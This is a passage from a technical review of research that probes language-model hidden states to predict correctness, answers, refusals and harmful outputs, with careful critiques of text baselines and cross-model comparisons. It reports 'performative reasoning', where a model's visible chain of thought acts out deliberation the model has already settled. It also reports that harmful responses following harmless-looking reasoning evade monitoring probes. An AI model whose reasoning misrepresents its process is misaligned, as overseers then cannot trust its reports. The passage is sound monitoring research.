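The 84% falls short of the 90% target, although Ashok and May describe the error bound as provable. Their threshold rule doesn't account for chance variation in the validation set. If the probe is confident on 50 validation prompts and right on 45, it meets the target exactly. But the standard error is about 4 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 84%. The formal guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the validation prompts. The 90% is best read as a target that the probes usually met.

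Among Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were easier to predict. Longer outputs were harder to predict, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.06 between output length and the probe's accuracy. The explanations in Ashok and May's examples are a sentence or two long, so this result provides little evidence about responses of several hundred tokens.

Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong, but accuracy was close to guessing. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error that the model has no way to recognize. Dong and colleagues did better than guessing on what looks like the same task, using different datasets, flexible probes and a search over layers.

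The question format may account for some of the disagreement. Ashok and May reduced every question to two options, so a model that only guesses is right half the time. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 80% right. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model was guessing would classify all the wrong answers correctly but only 75% of the right ones, for an accuracy of 87.5% on balanced classes. Lucky guesses therefore lower the score, but not nearly enough to explain a result close to 50%.

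### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used open-ended questions to avoid lucky guesses. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters under greedy decoding. They trained the difference-of-means probe only on trivia questions, then applied it to other kinds of questions without retraining.

| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
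|---|---|
| Trivia (not used in training) | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| The country a city belongs to | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

These results indicate that a model's hidden states contain some warning of its mistakes. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pushed them to answer, and the questions that got this reply had the lowest scores. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. The probe may therefore detect how familiar the subject of a question is, which would often be enough to predict whether the model can answer it.

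Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal does not extend to mathematical reasoning. But it worked well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the failure is limited to word problems that take several steps. The failure is also one of transfer between kinds of question, since probes trained and tested on the same kind gave reasonable results on all the datasets. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, except for a few pairs such as cities and notable people. A single "I will get this right" signal should have produced similar directions, so the evidence fits better with several signals, each tied to a kind of question, with the one for trivia covering an unusually broad range.

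### Reading the answer while the model reasons

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how early in the chain of thought a probe can predict the final answer. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that need several steps.

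Linear probes on single tokens were about as accurate as guessing. Ashok and May's probes succeeded, but they always read the same position at the end of the prompt. In the middle of a chain of thought, the latest token may be a comma or part of a formula, and its hidden state may not contain the answer even if a state twenty tokens earlier did. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which take a weighted average of the hidden states so far and learn which tokens to weight most.

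They compared the probe with two other methods. In the first, forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately. In the second, they gave the partial text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to name the answer the reasoning had settled on, or to reply that there was none yet.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were both highly accurate from the start, well before the text revealed an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from beginning to end. In one example of what Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning, the question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave high confidence to option B as soon as the prompt ended, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

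On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Forced answering doesn't use a probe and showed the same pattern, so the probes' slow start probably wasn't just a failure to transfer from MMLU-Redux, the only dataset they were trained on. The difference between the two benchmarks was larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. Answers to MMLU-Redux questions also became decodable later in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 than in the full model, which suggests that answers appear later when a question is harder for the particular model.

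The answer a probe predicts early in a response is not always the model's final one. On a question about Python, the probe favoured an option that was correct for an older version of the language. Thirty-eight steps into its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Across MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were about twice as frequent per step in responses where the probe had not been confident throughout as in those where it had. So some of the later text reflects changes in what the model will answer rather than performance.

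Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with "similar accuracy". All the probe results come from the best-performing layer, so they may be slightly optimistic if that layer was chosen using the same questions.

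*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) predicted whether the final response would be harmful and whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong. Across seven reasoning models, probes for harmfulness that read only the latest token had an average AUROC of 0.72. Using each feature's highest value across all tokens so far raised this to 0.925, and averaging the values did nearly as well. Single-token readings were also erratic, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

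Some of this success may come from recognizing harmful requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes on labels that described existing text rather than what the model went on to do. On Qwen3-14B, these probes reached 0.959, compared with about 0.97 for probes trained on the model's actual behaviour. Harmful responses that follow harmless-looking reasoning are harder to detect. The probes caught roughly 40% of them at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of other responses.

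A probe applied during a response can also succeed by detecting something that has already happened. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) distinguishes this from prediction for responses that degenerate into loops. On Apertus and Llama models, more than half of the probes' first alarms came before the loop began. On Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but typically only after the loop had started, and they were no more likely to flag tokens just before the loop than earlier tokens.

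## Checking whether the probe only reads the question

A probe that predicts a model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.8 may be detecting that the model lacks a particular fact, or only that the question is about an obscure subject. Testing the probe on shuffled labels can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to predict the real labels from the wording of the question alone and measure how much better the probe does than that baseline.

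### Why a hidden state can't contain more than the prompt

The model computes its pre-generation hidden state h from the prompt x and its weights. The weights are the same for every prompt, so h is a fixed function of x. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing a signal can't add information about anything else. For a response attribute g, this gives

I(g; h) ≤ I(g; x),

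where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds for both greedy and sampled responses. If a probe can predict response length from h, some function of the prompt's text must predict it at least as well. One such function is to run the model on the prompt and apply the probe.

A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is easy to extract from the hidden state. If someone asks where a minor painter was born, whether the model will answer correctly depends on what its weights encode about that painter. A text reader trained on the model's past results can learn that the model usually fails on minor painters, but not that this painter is an exception. By the end of the prompt, the model may already have retrieved facts about the painter, and a weighted sum of the hidden state may be enough to detect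 that it has.

The natural comparison is with a text baseline, which predicts the same label from the prompt's text alone. The simplest one uses only the prompt's length. A TF-IDF baseline gives each word a weight that is higher if the word is frequent in this prompt and rare in others, then fits a linear predictor to the weights. Stronger baselines use a pretrained text encoder or fine-tune a language model. A probe may beat a weak baseline only because the baseline misses information in the prompt. No baseline short of the model itself is the strongest possible, since a powerful enough one could reproduce the model's entire computation.

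In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. When the model reasoned before deciding, a probe on its hidden state before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. That is clearly better than guessing, but a baseline that read only the conversation reached 0.631, with overlapping margins of error, so the probe may have detected only features of the conversation. A probe on the hidden state after the reasoning reached 0.976.

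Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a copy of the model to decide immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997 on this copy, compared with 0.621 for the text. The copy outputs its decision as the next token, so the result confirms only that the method can find a decision when there is one.

### Features of a question that predict mistakes

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo describe several features of questions that let a probe predict correctness without any information about the model. They call these question-side shortcuts.

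The topic is the most obvious feature of a question that a probe could use. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can score well by predicting a mistake on every history question. But it would be wrong on questions about Abraham Lincoln if the model usually answers those correctly.

Accuracy also varies with the type of question. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Incomplete answer keys, such as the one for ParaRel (a set of short factual questions), add to the problem when the omissions are concentrated in one topic.

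Some datasets have labels that can't depend on the model. SelfAware labels questions as answerable or unanswerable, and "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable for every model. As Seo and colleagues point out, a classifier needs reading comprehension to predict these labels, but not information about a particular model's knowledge.

A probe can also use the date in a question as a shortcut. Models tend to fail on questions about events after their training data ends, and such questions often name a recent year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) weakened this link by adding obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two thirds of these obscure questions, so an early date was no longer a reliable sign that the model would answer correctly.

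### Subtracting what a small text encoder can predict

Any list of shortcuts would be incomplete, so Seo and colleagues estimate the shortcuts' total effect. They use sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, less than 1/300 the size of Llama-3-8B. They assume that sBERT recognizes topics and question types about as well as Llama does, but contains too little knowledge to indicate which facts Llama has learned.

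The procedure trains one small network to predict whether Llama answers correctly from Llama's own hidden state, and another to predict the same labels from sBERT's vector for the question. The second network's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Subtracting the AQE from the first network's score gives an estimate of the model's self-awareness.

They applied this to ParaRel and to Explain, a set of requests for longer descriptions. Each dataset has one version in which training and test questions share topics and another in which the test questions cover new topics. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

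| Test | Probe on Llama | sBERT baseline (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, shared topics | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Explain, shared topics | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain, new topics | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

On ParaRel with shared topics, a reader with no access to Llama's hidden states achieved 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing. This strongly suggests that a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence of self-awareness. With new topics, both scores fell, but the difference between them doubled. Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe relies more on information about the model when shortcuts in the question are weaker. On Explain, however, the difference shrank by more than half.

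The larger difference on ParaRel may not support the paper's interpretation. Subtracting the scores assumes that the contributions from the question and the model are additive, but AUROC can't exceed 100. A baseline of 82.61 leaves at most 17.39 points to gain, and the probe gained 35% of them. On new topics, it gained 30% of the available 42.45 points.

A different assumption about how the signals combine gives the same reversal. Suppose the question and the model provide two independent, normally distributed signals, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If a signal's AUROC is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the best combination of the two satisfies

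z² = z_question² + z_model².

With shared topics, the probe's score gives z = 1.214 and the baseline's gives z_question = 0.939, so z_model = 0.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of 78 for the model's signal alone. With new topics, z = 0.534 and z_question = 0.190, so z_model = 0.50 and the AUROC is 69. The model's contribution would then be smaller with new topics, even though the difference between the probe's and baseline's scores is larger. Real signals may not be normal or independent, but the example shows that which contribution appears larger can depend on how the baseline is subtracted.

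The assumption about sBERT is also doubtful. A small encoder may not detect that a name is obscure, or that a question takes two steps to answer. Any well-informed reader could notice these things, but if the probe detects them and sBERT doesn't, the method counts that as self-awareness. A stricter test would replace sBERT with another language model about as large as the one under study.

On ParaRel, a simpler signal did slightly better than the hidden-state probe when the topics were new. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and made predictions from the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This gave an AUROC of 73.12 with new topics, compared with the probe's 70.34, and 69.23 with shared topics. The probe's large advantage with shared topics therefore seems to have depended on having seen those topics in training.

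### Hard for people, or hard for the model

A question's difficulty for people is a property of the question, so a model can represent it without representing anything about its own abilities. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for people with each model's own success rate on about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, using students' results to rate each problem's difficulty. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. The table shows the range of rank correlations across these five cases.

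| Predictor | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, before generation | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| TF-IDF | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Prompt length | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

A problem's difficulty for students is thus easier to decode from the hidden states than how often the model will solve it. A probe trained to predict the model's success could get much of its score from difficulty for students, since problems that are hard for students are often hard for models.

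Some of the gap between the columns probably comes from the labels. The student ratings are based on many test takers, whereas GPT-OSS made only five attempts at each problem. When GPT-OSS solves more problems on all five attempts, more labels are tied at 100%, which leaves less variation to predict.

The probes beat TF-IDF by 0.15 to 0.19 on the models' success rates and by 0.09 to 0.15 on student difficulty. This fits the view that hidden states contain some information about the particular model, but TF-IDF can't represent a mathematical argument, so a stronger text baseline might match the probes. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the student ratings did. But the probe was trained on GPT-OSS's results, so a text baseline trained on the same results would be a fairer comparison.

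Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS on three sets of mathematics problems, taking a majority vote of five responses. From the lowest reasoning level to the highest, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. TF-IDF's AUROC also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, so the probe's lead shrank only from 0.10 to 0.06. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from failures being harder to predict from the problem by any method, not just from a change in the hidden states.

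A small neural network used as a probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the information remains but a linear probe can no longer extract it. But in another of their results, the same kind of network reached a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the success rate on the competition problems. One of the three test sets also has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 93.3% of them at the highest level, so it failed only two. If each set counts equally, a third of the average AUROC depends on how the probe ranked those two problems.

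### Wrong answers and refusals

The size of the probe's lead also depends on the attribute. Kazei compared probes with four baselines and counted only the lead over the strongest. One baseline used TF-IDF. The other three used numerical features of the question, such as its length and any year it mentioned, and two of them also used its subject area. The baseline with the most information also used the expected difficulty category that the dataset's author had assigned.

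For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe on hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the baseline. It was 3.0 points better on questions about events before the end of the training data and 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. All these differences were within the variation between test folds. The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines.

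Predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer worked better. The probe's lead was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but its 2.2-point lead for Llama 3.2 3B was within the variation between folds. However, refusals often begin with a characteristic word (many of Qwen's start with "As"), so the probe may have detected only the first word of the response.

Llama's lead for correctness was much larger, at 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two other sets of factual questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That stage could explain the difference, but no experiment has compared versions of Llama with and without it. Grading errors could also have affected the result, because Qwen3-1.7B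 graded all of Llama's answers.

### Removing prompt length from the hidden state

A researcher can remove a feature of the question from the hidden states and train the probe on what remains, instead of comparing the probe with a baseline. Di Cicco (2026) did this for prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B wrote a program for each of 444 coding problems from LiveCodeBench, and the label was whether the first attempt passed the tests.

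The method fits a line to each number h_j in the hidden state as a function of the prompt's length n in tokens, then subtracts the fitted value:

h_j′ = h_j − (a_j + b_j·n).

Di Cicco estimated a_j and b_j from the training tasks only. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 with the original hidden states and 0.842 after this correction. Length alone gave 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. So the probe was not just detecting long prompts.

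The correction doesn't account for anything else about the question. LiveCodeBench contains easy, medium and hard tasks, and a probe that recognized those levels from the subject or wording would pass this test. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained TF-IDF baselines on LiveCodeBench, which reached 0.83 to 0.86 for three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. These figures aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's 0.842, because the models were different and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. But they are close enough that a baseline using the words of the task might have matched the probe.

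Di Cicco limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so truncation may also have affected the labels. The probe could therefore have gained accuracy by predicting which tasks need long programs.

### Comparing two responses to the same question

Any text baseline may miss something about the question. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question avoids this problem, because the question's topic, wording and difficulty are the same for both. The researcher samples several responses to each question, keeps the questions that got both right and wrong responses, and counts how often the probe scores a right response higher than a wrong one to the same question.

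A predictor that uses only the question gives every response to it the same score, and because ties count as half, its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of every pre-generation probe, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical for all responses. Within-question AUROC is therefore informative only after the model has sampled some tokens and the responses have begun to differ. It can show when information about a particular response becomes available, but not whether a pre-generation signal comes from the question or from the model's own knowledge.

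Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how ordinary evaluations hide this distinction. AUROC compares every right response with every wrong one, so it splits into

AUROC = λ·AUROC_within + (1 − λ)·AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. With one response per question, λ is zero, and the score measures only how well the probe ranks different questions.

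*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, attempted each task ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each run its task's failure rate, without observing the run, has an AUROC of 0.90.

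The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 18 of these, both members come from the same task and the predictor gives them the same score, so λ = 0.18 and AUROC_within = 0.5. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90. λ shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the larger datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, over 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models.

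Bulut used this test to re-examine a published claim that a model's hidden states predict correctness after only four tokens. A close reconstruction reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but only 0.496 when it compared responses to the same problem, and it did no better than guessing on that comparison at any of the ten positions tested. In a separate set of 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, predicting each response's correctness from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873.

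A probe trained across problems might score badly within a single problem because it learned how difficult each problem is and ignored weaker signals. One remedy is to subtract from each hidden state, before training the probe, the average over all attempts at the same problem, which removes whatever those attempts have in common. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for models that refine a response all at once. Bulut also tried a probe aimed at differences within problems, but it found only a small average signal, concentrated in three problems with few failures.

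### A signal after 48 tokens, and other readers of the same text

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clearer signal within questions. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered artificial logic questions, and the probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Kirin excluded responses that appeared to state an answer in those tokens.

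On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the sampled tokens. That baseline included no measure of difficulty. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and other features of the question to the baseline. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero. Adding the hidden state from the end of the prompt to the baseline raised its score only from 0.681 to 0.709, so there was little sign that the hidden state contained extra information before generation.

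In 73 pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, the probe scored the correct response higher 74% of the time, with a confidence interval from 64% to 83%. Question difficulty can't explain this result, because both responses in a pair answer the same question. But the data processing argument still applies after generation begins. The hidden states are then a function of the prompt and the 48 generated tokens, so the fair comparison is between the probe and a reader of that same text.

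Kirin's comparisons show how much the choice of reader matters. On the first set of questions, TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.641, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B had 0.552, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a model designed for classifying text, had 0.770. A researcher who tried only the first two would have concluded that the hidden states contained much more accessible information than the text. But DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first answer it stated instead of the last, while the probe scored 0.777. On the second set, which used first-answer labels throughout, DeBERTa did about as well as the probe across questions and ranked 72% of the within-question pairs correctly, compared with 75% for TF-IDF.

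The probe and the text readers may have been detecting how early a response would state its answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs from the second set, the wrong response stated its answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The first 48 tokens and their hidden states may therefore contain signs that the model will answer early, without the model representing whether its answer will be correct.

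The result has not replicated elsewhere so far. On GSM8K, the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs. On the logic questions, with a related version of the model, it was right in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals included 50%, but they were wide enough to allow a modest effect.

The tests on agents were larger and found even less signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from two models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. After one to ten turns of work, the average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. In control tests, the probes detected a strong signal when the researchers inserted one. For the second model, the data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

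In another dataset, where predictions came from the agents' observable behaviour instead of their hidden states, information about a particular run did appear in later turns. Among runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The score also depended on the agent's ability. Across 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest and no better than guessing for the two strongest, at 0.444 and 0.490.

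## Checking whether another model's hidden states predict as well

A stricter alternative to a small text encoder is a second language model, similar in size to the target model. Both models receive the same questions, and the researcher trains two probes to predict whether the target answers each one correctly. The self-probe uses the target's hidden states, and the external probe uses the second model's. If both probes predict equally well, the signal probably concerns the question or something language models have in common.

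A win for the self-probe is harder to interpret, because the target may simply have more informative hidden states about every question. To check for this, each model has to serve in both roles. Let s(A→B) be the AUROC when model A's hidden states predict model B's success. The average advantage of self-prediction is then

½[s(A→A) + s(B→B)] − ½[s(A→B) + s(B→A)].

If A predicts both models better than B does, its advantage raises one term on each side and cancels out. The same happens if B's mistakes are easier to predict.

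### Predictors that work across models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using fine-tuned language models instead of probes. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions to predict, with a "yes" or "no", whether a named model would answer correctly. In the version that corresponds to pre-generation prediction, it received only the question. The table gives AUROC.

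| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen's hidden states predicted Llama's correctness slightly better than Llama's own did. The formula gives an average self-advantage of about 0.01, as it does for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly the same size. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

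When the predictors could also read Llama's response, Qwen reached 0.875 and Llama 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gap to Qwen's greater knowledge, which makes wrong answers easier to detect. A comparison made after the response therefore partly measures the difference in the two models' knowledge.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on the combined results of eight models. Given only the question, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single target model's results. Much of what makes a question hard for one model evidently makes it hard for others.

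A fine-tuned model may fail to use information that its hidden states contain, so this isn't a direct test of the probes. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) did use hidden states, to decide which model should receive a question. It used the prompt activations of six open models to predict the success of eleven target models, including closed ones. Qwen3.5-122B's activations gave the best predictions for every target, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.91 (0.84 for GPT-5). The paper reports that another model's hidden states often predicted an open target's success better than the target's own did.

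Those questions came from ten benchmarks of unequal difficulty, so a probe could gain a lot by recognizing the benchmark. When Varshney and colleagues left one very hard benchmark out of training in a separate test, the AUROC on its questions was only 0.64. The high scores show that another model's hidden states can predict success across a mixed collection of questions, but they don't show what those states would miss among similar questions.

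The same approach works for response length. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) used probes on one 4-billion-parameter model's prompt activations to predict how much several reasoning models would write. Length depended mostly on the problem, and the probes were worst at predicting differences between the models.

Applying a probe trained on one model to another model's own hidden states is a related but different test. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes such a probe, applied after converting both models' states to common coordinates. On trivia questions, its AUROC was at most 1.5 points lower (on a 100-point scale) than that of a probe trained on the second model. This suggests that different models encode the signal in a similar form. But the probe still reads each model's own state, which could contain information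 about that model that other models' states lack.

### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

A self-probe might also detect a real property of the model other than whether its answer is correct. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly write "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and that city. For an obscure person, it may have no relevant association and still name a plausible city.

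Cheang and colleagues separated these errors by blocking attention from the words that name the subject and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Probes on the final token distinguished LLaMA's right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69 (0.92 and 0.63 for Mistral-7B). Cheang and colleagues infer that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Some of the contrast comes from the sorting rule, which defines unassociated errors as those that depend only weakly on the subject. However, changing the hidden states at the subject's name had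 similar effects on associated errors and right answers.

This is evidence against a general "I will be right" signal, but it doesn't settle whether a model has privileged access. A hidden state that reflected whether recall succeeds would still contain information about the particular model, because recall could succeed in one model and fail in another. Cheang and colleagues did not train external probes, but they found that a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which involve no language model, detected LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. Most of the signal for those errors is therefore available outside LLaMA.

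*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) raises a similar doubt about probes trained to predict whether a given answer is correct. When the model misjudged an answer, the probes' predictions often matched the model's judgement rather than the answer's actual correctness.

### Testing only where models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) argues that evaluating on a whole test set can hide privileged information. If the target model and another model usually succeed on the same questions, the other model's hidden states can predict the target's success by encoding the other model's own success.

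The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all three with greedy decoding. Three datasets required factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two contained mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). The main probes were linear and read the hidden state at the question's last token, at every fifth layer. Each language model served as both target and source. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors without answering questions, was an additional source.

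On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. They matched probes on the best external language model for two of the three target models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. Gemma's self-probe did have an advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for the other two models. Its advantage could therefore come from better representations of the questions in general.

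The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of benchmarks, and that the overlap was greater among more accurate models.

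Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on the disagreement subset, where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on this subset because an external probe could then predict perfectly whether the target was right by detecting whether the source was right and reversing the result.

On these subsets, self-probes beat external probes in all nine combinations of three targets and three factual datasets. Every difference was statistically significant, and the pattern held when the probes were small neural networks. In mathematics, external probes matched or beat the self-probes.

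Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%. This appears to be a share of the possible improvement, (self − external) / (1 − external), rather than five points of AUROC. They also ran a harder comparison that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible source. For the three original targets, the self-probe then led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, or 3.2% to 6.8% of the possible improvement. Seven of the nine leads remained significant.

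The leads were larger at the best layer. The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best external probe's on disagreements, with Qwen-3-32B included.

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.056 | +0.081 | +0.035 | +0.005 | −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.065 | +0.030 | +0.042 | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.033 | +0.039 | +0.031 | +0.011 | −0.096 |
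| Qwen-3-32B | +0.005 | +0.012 | +0.045 | +0.001 | +0.015 |

The large negative values for GSM1K are less reliable than the others. Pairs of the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems, so each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.04. Choosing the best of several external probes also biases the comparison in favour of them. On MATH, where each pair disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, the difference is close to zero.

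The advantage on factual tasks was near zero or slightly negative in early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 (25% to 40% of the way through the layers tested), and kept growing in later layers. There was no trend with depth on MATH, and on GSM1K the external probes did better at most depths.

### Does the subset handicap the external probe?

Suppose that models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them both are right or both are wrong. A probe on B's hidden states predicts perfectly which questions B answers correctly, and a researcher uses its predictions for A. The probe is right about A on those 800 questions and wrong on the other 200, so its accuracy is 80% overall and 0% on the questions where the models differ.

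If a self-probe on A also scores 80% overall, and is equally accurate on agreements and disagreements, it gets 640 of the agreements and 160 of the disagreements right. It leads the other probe by 80 percentage points on the disagreements and trails it by 20 on the agreements.

The subset therefore does put the external probe at a disadvantage by construction, because anything B's hidden states encode about B's own success now pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. But this disadvantage exists only if B's hidden states contain information specific to B. If both models encoded only the same features of the question, restricting the test to this subset would affect both probes alike.

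A self-probe advantage on disagreements is therefore evidence that at least one of the two models encodes something about itself. It doesn't show which one, and its size reflects both what A's hidden states reveal about A and what B's reveal about B. If three models are compared and there is an advantage in every pairing, at least two of them must encode such information, assuming all three represent the questions equally well.

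Real external probes score well above the AUROC of zero they would get on disagreements by simply copying the other model's success. Their scores can be calculated from the reported differences and percentages. On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe leads the external probe by 0.034, which is 6.8% of the possible improvement, so the external probe scores 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50 and the self-probe 0.53. Across the nine factual combinations, averaged over layers, the external probes score about 0.48 to 0.56 and the self-probes about 0.50 to 0.57. No self-probe exceeds 0.59 even at the best layers, so these probes extract very little of whatever the models encode about themselves.

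Both scores are low because general difficulty is of little use for predicting which of two models will succeed. It can even make predictions worse than guessing, as it does for Llama on MATH, where both probes score about 0.4. This is probably because the other models are stronger at mathematics and tend to fail only on harder problems. A probe that detects difficulty predicts that Llama will fail on those problems too, but the subset includes only the ones Llama solved.

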